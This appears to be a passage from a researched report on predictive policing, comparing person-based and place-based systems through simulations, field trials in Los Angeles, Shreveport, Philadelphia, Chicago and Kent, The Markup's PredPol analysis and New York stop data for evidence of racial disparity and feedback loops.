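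Each simulation covered 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether the system learned from officers' discoveries alone or also from public reports, which covered 40% of crimes. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times. One officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood, two had a 75% chance and three had an 87.5% chance.

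For three of the study's fairness measures, the table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each measure got worse. The racial gaps are between the average Black neighbourhood and the average white one.

| Result | PredPol | One-month heat map | One-year heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial gap in police share grew over time | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime grew | 6 | 4 | 6 |
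| Police became less evenly spread over neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |

On average over the 300 days, PredPol did better than this table suggests. It was the most accurate method in seven settings, meaning officers detected the largest share of crimes. It had the smallest racial gap in police share in five settings and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. But its unfairness usually grew faster, although the racial gap in police share usually changed fastest with the one-month heat map. By the last day, the one-year heat map was the most accurate in six settings. A city that judged these systems after a few months could reach a different conclusion from one that waited several years.

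Oakland's ban on predictive policing exempts maps of past crimes, but these results weaken the case for that exemption. In the Baltimore simulation, such heat maps also produced feedback and were often less fair on average than the forecasts.

Patrols tended to shift towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol was trained on aggravated assaults, and towards white neighbourhoods when it was trained on all crimes. The researchers call a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of police exceeds its share of crime. With all crimes, eight of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed were white, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. In some settings the racial gap shrank for a time, but only because patrols were moving from one group's neighbourhoods to the other's, and it might have grown again in a longer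 run.

These figures may not describe people accurately. The study counts a neighbourhood as Black if Black residents outnumber every other racial group, so a neighbourhood with 21 Black and 20 white residents counts the same as one that is entirely Black. Its racial gap therefore measures a difference between neighbourhoods, not individuals. The study also treats recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. If Baltimore's police had recorded a larger share of the offences in Black neighbourhoods, crime there would look higher than it was, and an excessive number of patrols could look proportionate.

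### The assumed link between patrols and records

Every simulation of feedback needs a rule for how a patrol turns into a record, and researchers have chosen very different ones.

| Simulation | Crimes that officers discover | Crimes that the public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Lum and Isaac | 20% extra in targeted squares | Included in the original police records |
| Ensign and colleagues | The true crime rate of the district they visit | None, or the true rate in both districts |
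| Akpinar and colleagues | None | 13% to 33%, depending on the district |
| The Baltimore study | 50% for each officer in the neighbourhood | None, or 40% everywhere |

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on this choice. The researchers extended the Bogotá simulation with 105 combinations of assumptions, in which the police learned of 80% to 100% of crimes in hot spots and 20% to 50% elsewhere. On average, their measure of unfairness between districts rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The assumed discovery rate outside hot spots, which no police force knows, explained 69% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, while the rate inside hot spots explained about 5%. The researchers say they know of no real-world data that could validate such a simulation. Still, their result suggests keeping some officers outside the predicted hot spots so that crimes there also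 enter the records.

None of these simulations lets a patrol prevent a crime. If patrols deter burglars, a hot spot will produce fewer reports and the software will send officers elsewhere, which could weaken the loop or even reverse it. Deterrence may well be the stronger effect for burglary, but officers who spend more time in an area probably add more drug possession records than they prevent. A field trial like the one PredPol's developers ran in Los Angeles can measure arrests directly, but that trial did not track the long-term effects of feedback.

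The simulations also don't model anything smaller than a neighbourhood. They show where officers go but not whom they stop, so they can't show whether feedback widens the disparity between neighbours. They also leave out other uses of the crime records. An arrest in a hot spot goes on somebody's criminal record, where a person-based system may later count it towards that person's score.

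## Field trials and paired comparisons of person-level and place-level prediction

Field trials can measure some of what simulations have to assume, at least over a few months. Researchers have run randomised trials of place-based forecasts in Los Angeles, Shreveport and Philadelphia, and a non-randomised evaluation of the first version of Chicago's person-based list. None of these studies compared officers given a map with officers given a list of people, so none directly tests what happens when a rule replaces one with the other. The evidence on that question is indirect, and part of it comes from outside policing.

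### An algorithm against human analysts in Los Angeles

In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the algorithm behind PredPol in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board. Each day, the algorithm and a human analyst separately marked squares about 500 feet across where they predicted burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, usually 20 per shift. Officers then received one of the two maps, chosen at random. The maps looked the same, and neither officers nor commanders knew there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days, 249 with the algorithm's map and 261 with an analyst's.

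The algorithm predicted where crimes would happen better than the analyst did. In the Southwest division, its squares contained 4.7% of the target crimes on days when officers did not have its map. The analyst's squares contained 2.1% on equivalent days. Each set covered about 1.3% of the division.

How much crime the patrols prevented is less certain. For every 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the algorithm's squares, the division had about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4%, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. The estimated reduction for the analysts' maps was 3.5%, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018) that the data are not precise enough to show that the algorithm's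 maps reduced crime more than the analysts' did.

Another weakness of the 7.4% figure is that the random draw decided which map officers used but not how long they spent in the squares. Officers patrolled the squares when they had no calls to answer, so they probably had more time to do so on quiet days, and low crime may have caused some of the extra patrolling. A simpler comparison that relies only on the draw shows almost no difference. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 target crimes on the algorithm's 62 days and 347 on the analyst's 62 days. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

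The algorithm also kept sending officers back to the same blocks. In Southwest, 97% of the squares it picked were on its map again the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. People living in those squares would have been exposed to the patrols, and to any benefit or harm from them, for much longer.

### Arrests by race on the two maps

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to check whether the algorithm's maps led to racially biased arrests, counting arrests for any crime. Across each division as a whole, the racial makeup of the people arrested was almost the same on days with and without the algorithm's map (p = 0.70), and total arrests did not rise significantly on days with it. But inside the marked squares, police made nearly twice as many arrests when they used the algorithm's map. The table gives the numbers, with North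 Hollywood's adjusted for its unequal number of days.

| Division | Map | Black people arrested in squares | Latino people | White people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 2 | 23 | 8 | 33 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 9 | 37 | 15 | 61 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 9 | 19 | 6 | 34 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 15 | 31 | 11 | 57 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 71 | 25 | 6 | 102 |
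| Southwest | Algorithm | 158 | 44 | 6 | 208 |

The racial shares of arrests inside the squares did not differ significantly either (p = 0.40), but the number of arrests there rose across the three divisions, from 82 to 182 for Black people, from 67 to 112 for Latino people and from 20 to 32 for white people. Brantingham and colleagues point out that the algorithm's squares also had more crime, and that arrests per reported crime were no higher there. Since arrests in the divisions as a whole did not rise significantly, the algorithm seems to have changed where police arrested people more than how many they arrested.

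With so few arrests, the researchers could have missed a fairly large racial effect. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analyst's squares and 76% in the algorithm's. The true difference could be anywhere from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The figures for whole divisions are more precise but less relevant, because about 94% of arrests on the algorithm's days happened outside its squares. Arrest records also omit people officers questioned or searched and then let go.

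The main limitation for a rule about units of analysis is that the analysts chose places too, and officers had the same discretion inside either set of squares. The result on race therefore compares two ways of choosing places, and can't show whether targeting places leads to fairer arrests than targeting people. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't show that the arrests were fair. They limit their conclusion to forecasts that use only the times and places of reported crimes, and say that pessimism may be warranted about systems that add personal information.

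### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Early reports from police departments were encouraging. In Atlanta, crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones that piloted PredPol in 2013 and rose in zones without it, according to R Street. But crime trends in two zones can easily differ from those elsewhere for reasons unrelated to the software, and randomised trials in other places have produced weaker evidence that predictive policing reduces crime.

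*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014), a report from the research institute RAND, describes a field trial in Shreveport, Louisiana. The police built a model that estimated the chance of at least one property crime in each block-sized square over the next month. In three randomly chosen districts, officers worked overtime in squares where the estimated chance was 40% or more. In three matched districts, officers worked overtime at clusters of recent crimes. Like the Los Angeles trial, this one compared two ways of choosing places.

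Over seven months, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per district in the districts that used the forecasts and by about 24 in those that did not, compared with the same months of the previous year. The difference of 16 has a standard error of about 54, so the true effect could have been anything from roughly 120 fewer crimes to 90 more. RAND calculated that the trial had a good chance of detecting a fall in crime only if it was about 30% or more. The districts using forecasts also cut the monthly hours they spent on the project by more than 60% before the trial ended. In two of them, crime was significantly lower than in their matched districts during the first four months, but the difference did not last.

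The Shreveport evaluation reports that officers in two districts, once they reached a forecast square, looked for people who were breaking minor ordinances or acting suspiciously. If someone they stopped had no serious record or warrant, they asked for information about property crime in the area. If the person did have one, they searched them and made an arrest where they could. The forecast identified no individuals, but how officers treated a person still depended on that person's criminal record. A ban on person-based systems would leave this discretion within places untouched, since the officers used a record check and not a score.

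Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, tested how police should respond to a forecast. They randomly assigned 20 of Philadelphia's police districts to four groups of five:

- In one group, commanders told officers about the predicted squares at roll-call and asked them to spend time there when they could.
- Another group also had a marked patrol car that stayed in or near the squares.
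- A third had plain-clothes officers in an unmarked car instead.
- The control group policed as usual, without access to the software.

The trial ran for eight hours a day over two three-month phases, one for property crime and one for violence. Marked cars reduced property crime in the squares by an estimated 31%. The estimated reduction was 40% in the eight hours after the patrol ended, so offenders did not seem to be waiting for the car to leave. The other responses made no meaningful difference. Telling officers about the forecast was not enough, which suggests any benefit came from the extra car.

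The estimate of 31% is very uncertain, because few crimes happen in such small squares in eight hours. Some of the estimates for violence showed increases, also based on very few crimes. Ratcliffe and colleagues thought the reductions were probably too small to affect crime across a district or the city. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's registry of programme evaluations, rates the Philadelphia programme "No Effects".

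HunchLab, the software used in Philadelphia, could draw on crime records and other data such as household income, rents, vacant housing and population density. Race was not a listed input, but a trial that measures only crime would not detect whether rents or incomes were acting as proxies for it.

### Chicago's list of people

The pilot version of Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to predict who would be killed, a narrower purpose than that of its later scores for being "party to violence". *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the pilot. The pilot's model counted how many times police had arrested a person alongside someone who later became a homicide victim, and added links one step further away. In March 2013 the police put 426 people on the list, after reviewing the model's selections by hand.

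District commanders received the names but no specific instructions. The researchers observed 48 presentations by commanders at police management meetings, and in more than two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers either to visit the people on the list or to approach them if they saw them.

Some people with high scores were not on the list, either because the police left them off or because their district had too many others. The researchers weighted these people so that, as a group, they resembled the people on the list in age, arrest history and other respects. They then compared what happened to the two groups over the following year.

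People on the list were about as likely to be shot or killed as people in the matched comparison group. They were about 50% more likely to have a recorded street contact with police and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The arrest estimate is based on nine arrests, against five in the comparison group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The list had no visible effect on violence in the city. After the list appeared, monthly homicides fell by about four, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested earlier, fictitious start dates, so the decline must have begun before the list.

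The police said the extra arrests came from looking at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. This may have helped to solve some crimes, but it may also have drawn attention away from equally plausible suspects who were not listed. Officers may also have kept people on the list whom they already believed to be dangerous, in which case some of the arrests would have happened anyway. *Patrolling the Future* (2020), a student thesis, found that people eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely as similar people to be found not guilty of all charges. This is consistent with police arresting them on weaker evidence, but people with earlier drug arrests account for most of the result, and a single thesis is limited support.

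The list also did poorly at identifying who would be killed. Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were on it. About 0.7% of the people listed were killed, compared with 0.4% of other arrestees who had at least one link to a homicide victim and 0.003% of residents with no criminal record. People on the list were therefore more than 200 times as likely to be killed as residents with no record, but more than 99% of them were not killed that year.

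About 77% of the people on the list were Black, almost exactly the same share as in the larger pool of arrestees with links to a victim, so the scoring did not noticeably worsen the pool's racial disparity. But the pool came from arrests, and if police had arrested Black residents too readily, the model would have counted more links for them.

### Offender files and crime maps in Kent

Of these trials, the one in Kent, England, came closest to comparing person-level with place-level information. Mohler and colleagues ran their algorithm there on 58 days in early 2013 without giving the forecasts to officers. Unlike the analysts in Los Angeles, Kent's analyst spent three to four hours a day studying prolific offenders, then marked squares largely based on where those offenders and their associates lived, worked or spent time. The algorithm used only the times and places of past crimes.

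| Method | Crimes predicted in Maidstone | Crimes predicted in Sevenoaks |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, from crime records | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Analyst, mainly from offender files | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Map of the past seven days' crimes | 6.2% | 3.5% |

The analyst did worse than the algorithm and no better, statistically, than a simple map of the past week's crimes. Knowing who the prolific offenders were seems to have helped little in predicting where crimes would happen. But this was only one analyst, and a statistical model might have made better use of the same offender files. Those files may also be more useful for solving a crime than for predicting its location.

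The Kent maps also show that the form of an output can mislead. A square could be on the map because a particular offender lived there, but an officer who received only the map would have seen a place-based forecast. The extra patrols would have covered the offender's neighbours as well as him.

### Scoring pupils or choosing schools

Schools face a similar choice when they try to prevent pupils from dropping out, except that they are handing out help. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System that used more than 40 features to give every pupil in grades 6 to 9 a risk score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department did not tell schools how to act on the scores and did not systematically record what they did. As in Chicago, officials ranked individuals but had no plan for using the ranking.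 An alternative would have been to send extra teachers and tutors to the schools with the most dropouts, without scoring any pupils.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) used a mathematical model to compare allocating aid by individual prediction with allocating it by unit, such as a school or neighbourhood. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), they found that individual prediction works better only when inequality between units is low and the budget is high.

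A small example shows why both conditions can matter. Suppose three schools have 100 pupils each, and 90 of the 300 pupils will drop out without tutoring. A perfect scoring system would identify all 90, but buying the software and data costs as much as 30 tutoring places. Alternatively, the authority could give places to randomly chosen pupils in the school with the most expected dropouts, which costs nothing to run. The table shows how many future dropouts each method would reach.

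| Budget, in tutoring places | Unequal schools (60, 20 and 10 dropouts): by school | Unequal schools: by score | Equal schools (30 each): by school | Equal schools: by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 60 | 36 | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| 100 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 70 |

With 40 places, most of the money goes on the scoring system, and choosing a school is better even if the schools are all alike. With 60 places, scoring pupils is better if the schools are alike. If they differ, choosing the worst school is better, because 60% of its pupils need help and a pupil picked there at random is more likely than not to be one of them. With 100 places, scoring is better in both cases, because a programme without it gives many of its places to pupils who would have graduated anyway.

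If all 90 future dropouts attended one school, scores would not do better than choosing the school at any budget. Real scores also make mistakes. If only three in four of the pupils the system selected were at risk, a budget of 100 places would reach about 52 at-risk pupils in the unequal case, fewer than the 60 reached by choosing the school. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* cites a growing body of research suggesting that many aspects of people's lives may be hard to predict by any method, so better software may not close this gap. The paper also extends the model to limits on data, including limits that protect privacy. A ban on person scores can be seen as an extreme limit of this kind.

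*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) uses another theoretical model to show that when inequality between people is high or the budget is large, it can be better to give out help early than to wait for predictions about individuals to improve. The model does not compare individuals with units, but it has some bearing on schools, because an authority that knows last year's dropout rate for each school can act on it before it has years of records on every pupil.

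### What a ban on person scores would cost

Predictions for ordinary patrols would probably lose little accuracy if person scores were banned. A visible patrol car can deter a burglar even if the police don't know who the burglar is, and in Kent the offender files did not improve predictions of where to send patrols. The evidence is thin, but no trial described here contradicts this.

Losing person-level prediction could do much more harm to programmes that aim to reach the few people most at risk of gun violence. The pilot version of Chicago's list was so inaccurate that losing it would have made little difference. But Saunders and colleagues note that its developers later improved the model and reported that 29% of the 400 highest-ranked people were involved in gun violence over 18 months. A map of blocks could not identify individuals that precisely. If the figure is right, the list correctly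 identified about 116 people and wrongly identified about 284.

Whether 284 mistakes are acceptable depends on what happens to the people on the list. If a social worker offers each person help with housing or a job, the mistakes waste some money and may embarrass a few people, while the correct predictions may save lives. If police repeatedly stop everyone on the list, 284 people bear that burden because of a mistaken prediction. Saunders and colleagues similarly argue that false positives matter less when the intervention is harmless and cheap, but can become a huge problem when it is invasive.

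When everyone in a place is treated alike, the harm from mistakes also depends on the treatment. In the example with unequal schools, tutoring all 100 pupils in the worst school gives 40 of them lessons they did not need. If the treatment were a search for stolen goods, police would search 40 innocent people. Concentration makes it efficient to help a whole school or neighbourhood, but it also makes it easy to burden everyone there.

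An accurate person score could therefore reduce the number of people wrongly burdened, which is the best argument against banning such scores in policing. But that argument depends on officers without a score treating everyone in an area alike. In Shreveport, officers used suspicion and criminal records to decide whom to search. None of these trials compared a score with that kind of judgement, which is the comparison relevant to a ban.

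Lawmakers could try allowing person-level scores for offering help but banning them for identifying suspects. The EU's AI Act does something similar, because its ban covers only predictions of offending. Chicago's pilot list of likely victims would probably have been legal under the Act, though classed as high-risk. But the Chicago police looked for shooters using a prediction of who would be killed. A rule that allows scores for helping people would also have to keep them from detectives.

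## Records from police systems in use

Records from everyday policing cover far more places and years than field trials, which cover a few districts for a few months. Some records also give the race of every person stopped. But police did not choose where to patrol at random, so a pattern in the records may be due to local crime, old patrol habits or new software.

### PredPol's forecasts in 38 places

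The largest set of real forecasts became public by accident, when reporters at the technology site Gizmodo found millions of PredPol's reports on an unsecured server. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, worked with Gizmodo to analyse 5.9 million forecasts made for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) estimates that the software could have influenced patrols for more than one in 33 US residents.

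Each forecast gave the address at the centre of a square 500 feet across. The reporters used a Census Bureau tool to find the block group for each address. A block group is a cluster of city blocks, here with about 1,600 residents on average. It was the smallest area with recent figures on race and income. The reporters counted the forecasts in each block group, ranked the block groups within each city or county, and compared the residents of the top 5% and the bottom 5% with the population of that city or county.

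| Group | Places (of 38) where the group was over-represented in the most-targeted areas | Places where it was over-represented in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

These are minimum figures, which allow for sampling error in the census data. If the forecasts were unrelated to race, each group should be over-represented in very roughly half of the places, or 19. The evidence that PredPol spared white areas is therefore strong, but the Latino figure for the most-targeted areas would be weak evidence by itself. The Markup's best-known figure is that Black or Latino residents were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of 32 places. It seems to count places where either group was over-represented, which is an easier test to meet than over-representation of one specific group.

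Income mattered at least as much as race. Households earning less than $45,000 a year were over-represented in the most-targeted areas of at least 27 places. In 22 places, more than three-quarters of the public and subsidised housing stood in block groups with more forecasts than the median block group. In the typical place, the number of forecasts in a block group had a correlation of 0.27 with its number of low-income households, compared with 0.16 for Black residents, 0.14 for Latino residents and −0.26 for white residents. These correlations are weak, but they don't show the large differences between places. In Portage, Michigan, the most-targeted areas had at least seven times as many Black residents as the city overall. In Elgin, Illinois, the neighbourhoods with the most forecasts had twice as many low-income residents as the city average. Elgin's deputy police chief, Adam Schuessler,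 whose department has stopped using the software, called this "policing bias-by-proxy" in an interview for Gizmodo's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*.

PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica, replied that the data were incomplete and contained errors. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, said the files for at least 20 departments included "zombie reports", which the company had generated for internal tests after those departments stopped using the software. The Markup had removed forecasts from outside the dates when each department used PredPol, which it found by asking the departments or checking contracts and press reports. MacDonald also said police in Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many shifts, which produced extra forecasts. One block group there, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 forecasts in less than two years. The reporters kept the Jacksonville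 forecasts because the department had received them.

MacDonald's more important argument was that some areas received more forecasts because people there reported more crime. The Markup's main comparison can't test this because it measures forecasts against population, not crime. Surya Mattu, one of the reporters, also told Numlock News that crime isn't spread equally across a place. But the argument applies only to crimes that victims report. PredPol said it told police not to forecast drug offences because officers have so much discretion over them, yet its software made nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offences in Piscataway, New Jersey.

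### What the census match can establish

Matching forecasts to census block groups shows which neighbourhoods the software marked and who lived there, but not who lived in the marked squares, which were much smaller. To look more closely, the reporters used older, block-level census data for 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since 2010. In 89 of them, the block with the most forecasts had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the median block. In one mostly white block group in the Northridge area of Los Angeles, every forecast fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino. Analysis by block group may therefore have hidden some of the disparity, although the 135 were only 2% of all the block groups.

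Matching forecasts to the people who live nearby can also cause errors in the other direction. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many forecasts were for the car parks of shopping centres and other businesses in wealthy white neighbourhoods. The analysis counted these as forecasts about residents, but police there would have met shoppers.

A more serious gap is that nobody knows what most officers did with the forecasts. In Plainfield, New Jersey, records show officers responding to less than 2% of them, though these records may be incomplete. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they had never passed the forecasts on to individual officers. The Markup found only weak correlations between forecasts and arrests in the departments that supplied arrest data. So the well-documented disparity in the forecasts may have led to a much smaller disparity in patrols or stops.

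In all 11 departments with usable arrest data, the areas PredPol targeted most already had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. This is equally consistent with PredPol copying existing police habits and with those areas having more crime. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor would need a measure of crime that did not come from the police.

### Stops for weapons in New York

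New York's police recorded each stop separately, so researchers can study how officers treated individuals. *Precinct or Prejudice?* (Goel, Rao and Shroff, 2016) examined 760,502 stops between 2008 and 2012 in which officers said they suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. The success of these stops is easy to measure because the officer either found a weapon or did not. If officers stop Black people on weaker evidence than they require for white people, they should find weapons less often when they stop Black people.

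Goel and colleagues estimated the chance of finding a weapon from what an officer could have known just before each stop. They fitted a statistical model to 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010. The model used the person's race, sex, age and build, the time, the precinct, the reasons the officer gave, and whether the stop took place in public housing, on public transport or elsewhere. It also used the share of nearby stops that had turned up a weapon in the previous year, with closer stops given more weight. Because the effect of one variable may depend on another, the model included every pair of these variables, 7,705 terms in all.

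The researchers then tested the model on 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012 that they had not used to build it. When comparing a random stop that produced a weapon with a random stop that did not, the model gave the higher probability to the one that produced a weapon 83% of the time. Its probabilities also closely matched the actual results.

Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in only 3% of the stops. In 43% of the stops, the estimated chance of finding one had been below 1%, which makes it doubtful that officers had the reasonable suspicion the law requires. They found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped, 3.6% of the Hispanic people and 2.5% of the Black people.

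Much of that difference came from where the stops took place. Officers made most of them in areas with many murders, where most residents were Black or Hispanic, and they stopped people of every race there on little evidence. Goel and colleagues allowed for this by comparing white and Black people stopped in the same precinct and the same type of location. They then used the model to estimate how often officers would have found a weapon on the Black people they stopped if those people had been white and everything else on the form had stayed the same. The estimate was 3.8%, compared with an actual rate of 2.5%.

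| Comparison | White success rate divided by Black success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole city | 4.5 |
| Same precinct and type of location, on average | 2.0 |
| Same recorded circumstances, including the place | 1.5 |

Goel and colleagues do not use these ratios to calculate what percentages of the gap are due to place and to treatment, and the results would depend on the method. The citywide ratio of 4.5 is roughly the product of 2.25 for place, 1.3 for other circumstances and 1.5 for the difference that remains between people in similar situations. Comparing people in similar situations reduces the gap from 8.5 to 1.3 percentage points, so about 15% of it remains. By either measure, place accounts for more of the gap than the unexplained difference in treatment, but officers still seem to have stopped Black people on less evidence than white people in the same situation.

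The clearest example is public housing, where officers found weapons on 1% of the 42,941 Black people they stopped in 2011 and 2012. The model predicts that officers would have found weapons on 1.3% of them if they had been white, and on 2% if they had been Black but stopped on the street in the same precinct. Being in public housing lowered the standard of evidence for a stop more than being Black did. But if police set a lower standard in public housing, and most of the people they stop there are Black, the city will still have a racial disparity.

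"Place" in these results covers both where officers patrolled and how readily they stopped people there. The figure of 1.5 may understate unequal treatment. If officers stopped Black people for vague reasons such as "furtive movements" but white people only for a visible bulge, comparing stops with the same stated reason would remove part of the difference. Officers also wrote down their reasons after the stop, sometimes from habit.

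The study also suggests that scoring individuals does not have to make policing less fair. Police could have recovered half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops with the highest estimated chance of finding one. Black people made up 61% of those stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, but 44% of those in the tenth of stops rated most likely to find one. A simple checklist worked nearly as well. It gave 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for a suspicious bulge and 1 for the sights or sounds of a crime. In many high-crime precincts, officers would have needed more points to stop someone, because past stops there had rarely found a weapon. When the researchers applied the same threshold across the city, the checklist did considerably worse. In this case, information about the place would have protected people in heavily policed areas from stops that were unlikely to find a weapon.

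### Where officers spend their time

Stop records leave out officers who drive through a neighbourhood without stopping anyone. Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, measured police presence from the phones of 9,833 people who were probably patrol officers in 21 large American cities in 2017. They looked for phones that visited a police station on at least five days in a month. To count as a shift, a phone's movements had to go from home to the station, around the city, back to the station and home. They then added up the hours these phones spent in each block group, leaving out any movement above 50 miles an hour.

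Officers spent 3.6% more time in neighbourhoods where the Black share of residents was 10 percentage points higher. The difference was about 5% between neighbourhoods in the same city. Differences in population, income, education, murders and the rate at which residents returned census forms accounted for about 35% of the within-city difference. Murders are a reasonable guide to serious violence, but they are rare and may not reflect how often residents call the police about other things, so some of the remaining difference could be a response to calls.

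For six cities, including New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, Chen and colleagues also had the locations of arrests. The number of arrests in a neighbourhood equals the hours officers spend there multiplied by the arrests they make per hour, so the researchers could estimate how much each contributed to the disparity in arrests. After allowing for neighbourhood conditions, arrests per hour explained 43% of the extra arrests in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. The researchers subtracted this from the total and attributed the other 57% to police presence. Dividing their estimate for presence by their estimate for arrests gives about 47%, so presence explains around half by either method. The two results differ because, after the researchers transformed the data, the two parts don't add up exactly.

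This division resembles the earlier formula for separating place from discretion, but it compares neighbourhoods rather than people. More arrests per hour in Black neighbourhoods could mean that officers there are quicker to arrest, that they answer more serious calls, or that more crime happens in front of them. The arrest rate doesn't show whether officers treat Black and white residents of the same neighbourhood differently. A count of residents may also be the wrong comparison when many people on the street live elsewhere. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) uses phone data to estimate the racial makeup of the people present in different parts of New York, then re-examines police stops there.

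It is also unclear how much of the police presence comes from official deployment. According to UCLA Anderson Review, race generally had no effect on where officers were in the first hour of a shift, and more of them went into Black neighbourhoods around the third hour. If commanders' assignments were the main cause, the pattern would probably appear sooner. Officers may instead be choosing where to go or responding to calls, and a ban on crime maps would do little about either. Los Angeles was using PredPol in 2017, but the study does not separate time in forecast squares from other patrols, so it can't show what the software added.

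### From a place score to a person

A score for a place can affect a decision about a person in several ways, one of which American law openly allows. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the Supreme Court considered the stop of a man who ran away when he saw police in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. It held that being in a high-crime area does not by itself justify a stop, but that officers may take it into account. The area and the man's unprovoked flight together justified this stop. Chen and colleagues point out that if police are more likely to regard Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods as high-crime, they can lawfully stop people there on less individual evidence.

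The Court did not define a high-crime area, and officers have used the term loosely. New York's stop form had a box for it. An expert in the court case over the city's stops sorted the reasons officers gave, and did not count "furtive movements" alone as adequate grounds but did count "furtive movements" in a "high crime area". In the simple model that Goel and colleagues used to build their checklist, a tick in the box added nothing to the estimated chance of finding a weapon after accounting for the precinct and type of location.

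Ben Grunwald and Jeffrey Fagan compared police officers' descriptions of areas as high-crime with crime rates in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (2019), using more than two million New York stops. Officers had described almost every block in the city as high-crime at some point, and their descriptions had almost no correlation with crime rates. An area's racial makeup predicted the description better than its crime rate did.

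A forecast could improve on this, because it names a small area, a type of crime and a time. A defence lawyer could check whether the area really had more burglaries, and could argue that a burglary forecast is not evidence that a pedestrian has a gun. But a forecast could also make a poorly justified stop look scientific. Courts have not settled how much a software forecast should count. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard gunshots and stopped several men walking near a housing project. A federal appeals court ruled against the police. Some of the judges argued about predictive policing in separate opinions, but the court based its ruling on whether the gunshots had created an emergency, so it did not decide the question about forecasts.

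Arrests also link place-level policing to person-level scores, but more slowly. Suppose two people carry a little cannabis equally often, but police patrol one person's street three times as much. If the chance of arrest rises in proportion, that person is three times as likely to get a criminal record for the same behaviour. A system that scores people by their arrests will then rate that person as more dangerous, even though it has no data on patrols. Chicago's later Strategic Subject List counted drug arrests, among other things. In Los Angeles, police contacts counted towards a person's Chronic Offender score, so officers could raise it by questioning that person in a LASER Zone.

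The scoring rules show that this connection was possible, but no published figures show how many points came from targeted places. In the Los Angeles trial of PredPol, the software's maps concentrated arrests in the marked squares without significantly raising the total. If the same pattern held here, the software would mostly change who gets a record rather than how many people do.

A person-based system can also use someone's home address as an input. Police in Durham, England, used a tool called HART to predict whether people they had arrested would reoffend. The predictions helped decide who could join a rehabilitation programme instead of going to court. In *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018) describe a model with 34 inputs, most of them drawn from a person's criminal history but one of them their postcode. They acknowledge the risk of a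 feedback loop if police respond to the predictions by concentrating on the highest-scoring postcodes. Of the three connections, this is the most straightforward to regulate, because an auditor can see the postcode in the list of inputs. Removing it would not remove the effect of past patrols on the criminal history.

### Police forces that used both kinds of system

The best evidence on whether banning person scores leads police to rely more on place scores would come from forces that switched between the two. Los Angeles comes closest to such a switch. It ended Operation LASER in 2019 and PredPol in 2020, then adopted Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, under which officers still use crime data, along with residents' concerns, to choose locations. The department has therefore moved from listing people to choosing places, and from one way of choosing places to another.

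Activists in the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition allege that the new policy continues the old one under another name. The similarity in method is documented, but it doesn't establish that officers kept stopping the same people. Since July 2018, California has required the department to record the perceived race of everyone it stops, so a researcher could compare stops inside and outside the former LASER Zones before and after the change. The result would be hard to interpret because the department's Metropolitan Division cut back its vehicle stops in late 2019 after criticism over racial disparities, and the pandemic changed policing everywhere a few months later.

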